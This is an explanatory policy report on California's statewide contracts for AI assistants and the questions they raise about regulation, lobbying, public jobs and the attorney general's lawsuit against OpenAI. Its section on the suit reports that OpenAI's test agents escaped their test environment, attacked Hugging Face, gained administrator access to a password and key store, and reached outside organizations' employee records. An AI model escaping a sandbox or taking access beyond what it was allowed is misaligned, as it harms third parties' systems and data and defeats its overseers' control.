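The roles of buyer and regulator overlap most at the Government Operations Agency, which oversees CDT. Newsom also assigned the agency to advise him on stricter laws for Anthropic and its competitors. By 1 May 2027, it must publish the criteria for certifying safety reviewers. The roles overlap on a smaller scale at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports from AI developers under SB 53 and uses Claude to check state software.

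Neither agency has the final say. The legislature writes the laws, the attorney general enforces SB 53, and Newsom told the Government Operations Agency to consult national experts on its recommendations. No public evidence suggests that the contract influenced that work. However, the order doesn't require the agency to publish its recommendations, so outsiders may be unable to check whether it was lenient toward its suppliers. Publishing them would be a simple safeguard.

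The state's defenders can also point out that the contract isn't exclusive, so departments can buy ChatGPT or another assistant instead. Switching should be fairly easy for ordinary office work, such as summarizing reports. This protects the state from depending on Anthropic alone, but less so from depending on the industry, because a new safety law would usually cover Anthropic's main rivals too, and they might all object to it.

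The order of events doesn't fit the objection well. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 almost two years before the Claude agreement and reconsidered some of the bill's ideas less than three months after the agreement, so being a customer didn't stop him from proposing tougher rules. The timing doesn't prove that the contract had no effect, though, because the hacking incidents are a more likely reason why he reconsidered them than purchasing.

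Well before the agreement, critics had accused Newsom of being too gentle with technology companies. James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said a 2025 law on chatbots was "heavily watered down after major Big Tech industry pressure", according to WIND-AM's *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots*. OpenAI praised Newsom for signing it. His office had taken part in discussions of the bill, according to Tech Policy Press' *What tech bills California Governor Newsom signed or vetoed in 2025*. *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, by Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) of the privacy group EPIC, counts six major technology bills he vetoed that year, alongside many he signed.

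These critics complained before the Claude agreement existed, which suggests that if Newsom was lenient, he had other reasons. The state wants AI companies to stay and grow in California, and that is worth far more to it than a discount on software.

### Purchasing as a way to raise standards

Buying from AI companies can also give the state influence over them. Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy said in April that California was using procurement "as a policy lever", according to Axios' *California becomes the testing ground for AI rules* (2026). He argued that companies would have to show responsible practices to get access to the world's fourth-largest economy.

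A purchasing rule has limited power over AI companies, because a company that failed the state's standards could lose its sales to public bodies but still sell to everyone else in California. For a company of Anthropic's size, the lost sales might hurt less than the bad publicity. One advantage of a purchasing rule over legislation is that the state can put specific terms into a contract without waiting for a new law.

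So far, the state has used its influence as a buyer mainly to protect its own data. To support the argument that purchasing raises standards, it would need to adopt the certifications Newsom proposed in March or add contract terms on safety testing. It would also need to be willing to stop buying from a supplier that didn't comply.

### Lobbying and donations

Axios reported in April that Anthropic and OpenAI had been heavily involved in promoting California bills and ballot initiatives, often together with online safety groups and with mixed results.

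Anthropic's best-known political spending is national. According to Axios, it gave $20 million to a bipartisan advocacy group focused on AI safeguards and transparency. It was also setting up AnthroPAC, a political fund financed by voluntary employee contributions of up to $5,000 a year, which was expected to support federal candidates in both parties. Newsom was not a federal candidate at the time but would become one if he ran for president.

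No public evidence links this lobbying or spending to the Claude contract. CDT also invited any qualified company to make a proposal, which made it harder to reserve the contract for a favored supplier. The public evidence doesn't rule out private pressure, since neither side has released an account of the negotiations. The best places to look for signs of it would be California's lobbying and campaign finance filings and CDT's notes on how it compared the proposals.

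### Public jobs

Gonzalez and other union leaders have mostly focused on AI in workplaces generally, but the same concern applies to the state's own staff. If Claude lets four people do the work of five, a department with a tight budget may decide it needs only four. Newsom answered in June that AI should help employees "move faster, solve problems more effectively" and not replace them.

The results so far give little reason to expect large cuts. The tax department's call center, for example, saved a small amount of time, which the department planned to use to answer more calls. Departments with backlogs can likewise use the time they save to catch up.

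But Newsom's assurance is a statement of policy, and the governor who succeeds him in January could take a different view. The new law on firing covers how an employer decides to dismiss or discipline someone, so it wouldn't stop a manager from abolishing a job because Claude can now do most of it.

Any losses might also be hard to see. If a department has 1,000 employees and Claude saves each of them half an hour a week, that frees 500 hours a week, about the work of 12 full-time employees. The department could leave 12 jobs vacant as people retire, and without layoffs it would probably never have to give the kind of notice that the new layoff law requires. Unions would learn more from a yearly list of the positions each department left unfilled and why.

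Software can also make jobs worse without eliminating them. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the health care company Kaiser Permanente, told CalMatters that her hoarse voice had made her struggle with software that scores her empathy. The state hasn't said that it uses Claude to score employees. If it wanted to, the labor relations review described in CDT's risk forms would give unions a better chance of being heard before the software was in use.

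### Newsom's ambitions and Anthropic's home state

The agreement was useful to Newsom, who may run for president, and the conservative Washington Examiner called the moment "politically charged". Asked on 30 September whether he had set a deadline for deciding, Newsom said "that moment will arrive when it arrives", according to ABC News. He had told CNN that he wouldn't run if Kamala Harris did.

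CDT began the purchase of an AI assistant before the Pentagon label existed, so political benefit doesn't explain why the state bought one. The purchase was also politically risky for Newsom, because some members of the unions whose support he wanted might see a discount on Claude as a threat to their jobs. Politics may have affected how prominently his office announced the agreement, and perhaps how quickly the state finished it.

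The claim that California was rewarding a local company is difficult to test because so many AI companies are local. Newsom's office said in August 2025 that 33 of the world's top 50 private AI companies were in the state (*Governor Newsom partners with world’s leading tech companies to prepare Californians*, 2025). OpenAI and Google are Californian too, so choosing Anthropic over either of them would not obviously have favored the state's economy. The state has also worked with companies based elsewhere. Newsom's AI training agreements that August were with Google, Adobe, IBM, which is based in New York, and Microsoft, which is based in Washington state.

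### The suit against OpenAI

The state's dealings with OpenAI are a test of whether it can act against a company it buys from. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Fifteen days later, CDT finalized an agreement to buy OpenAI's products at a discount.

The suit is about OpenAI's testing of unreleased models. In July, its agents broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and data. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, according to the complaint as described in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

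OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. In one case, agents gained administrator access to the system that stores the company's passwords and keys. According to the state, other agents entered outside organizations' systems and reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses.

Bonta argues that OpenAI caused the Hugging Face attack by testing models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Lecher (2026), *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. The state alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance, a harm to the community as a whole, and that it broke the Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its testing.

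The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up money it gained unlawfully and pay a fine of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the fines would total only $200,000. The state could argue for a much higher count, such as by counting each misleading statement to a user as a separate violation. Even so, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more to the company than the fines.

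Stanciuc doesn't mention a claim under SB 53. This may be because the law's definition of a critical safety incident covers a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. In his September order, Newsom asked for advice on widening that definition.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He served a subpoena at the end of September, and his office complained that the company sent back mostly public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted documents (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI developer faces. No court had ruled on the allegations by early December.

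### How far the suit answers the objection

The suit shows that talks over a state contract didn't protect OpenAI from a serious legal challenge. OpenAI already had some state business, since Caltrans was using its technology through Accenture. If the prospect of a larger contract had made the whole state government reluctant to confront the company, Bonta would have had good reason to wait a few weeks.

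But different officials brought the suit and made the purchase. California voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, who can't fire him or order him to drop a case. Newsom appointed Bonta to fill a vacancy in 2021, but voters elected him to the office in 2022. CDT's director, by contrast, works for the governor. The suit is therefore good evidence that the attorney general acts independently of the state's purchasing, but much weaker evidence that Newsom or the departments under him do.

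This independence still matters because the attorney general also enforces SB 53. A governor who wanted to protect a supplier could veto a bill or delay a regulation, but could not stop Bonta from suing under a law already in force. Bonta has also faced criticism over his handling of OpenAI. In May, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups asked him to revisit the deal that let OpenAI complete its for-profit restructuring, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The groups argued that the deal didn't do enough to protect the company's charitable mission.

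The purchase is harder to defend than the suit. CDT completed the agreement even though another part of the state government had just accused OpenAI of endangering the public and withholding information. A fair defense is that a lawsuit isn't a finding of guilt. If the state refused to buy from every company it was suing, it could use unproven claims to punish suppliers, much as Anthropic accused the Pentagon of doing. Newsom's March order follows the same principle, because its proposed contractor rules would apply only after a court had found a violation.

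CDT could have continued with the purchase and still required OpenAI, for example, to notify the state promptly if its agents entered a public body's systems, or to give buyers the incident records that Bonta was seeking. Neither OpenAI nor the state mentioned such a term when the agreement became public. If the contract doesn't contain one, CDT missed an opportunity to use purchasing as the policy lever that Hoefer described.

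The case also can't show how the state would treat Anthropic, which became a statewide supplier first and supported SB 53. When Bonta's office announced the subpoena, it said it was monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with state law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state's response to a comparable incident involving Anthropic would be a more direct test. Bonta would have to decide whether to investigate, and CDT would have to decide whether hundreds of public offices should keep ordering Claude in the meantime.
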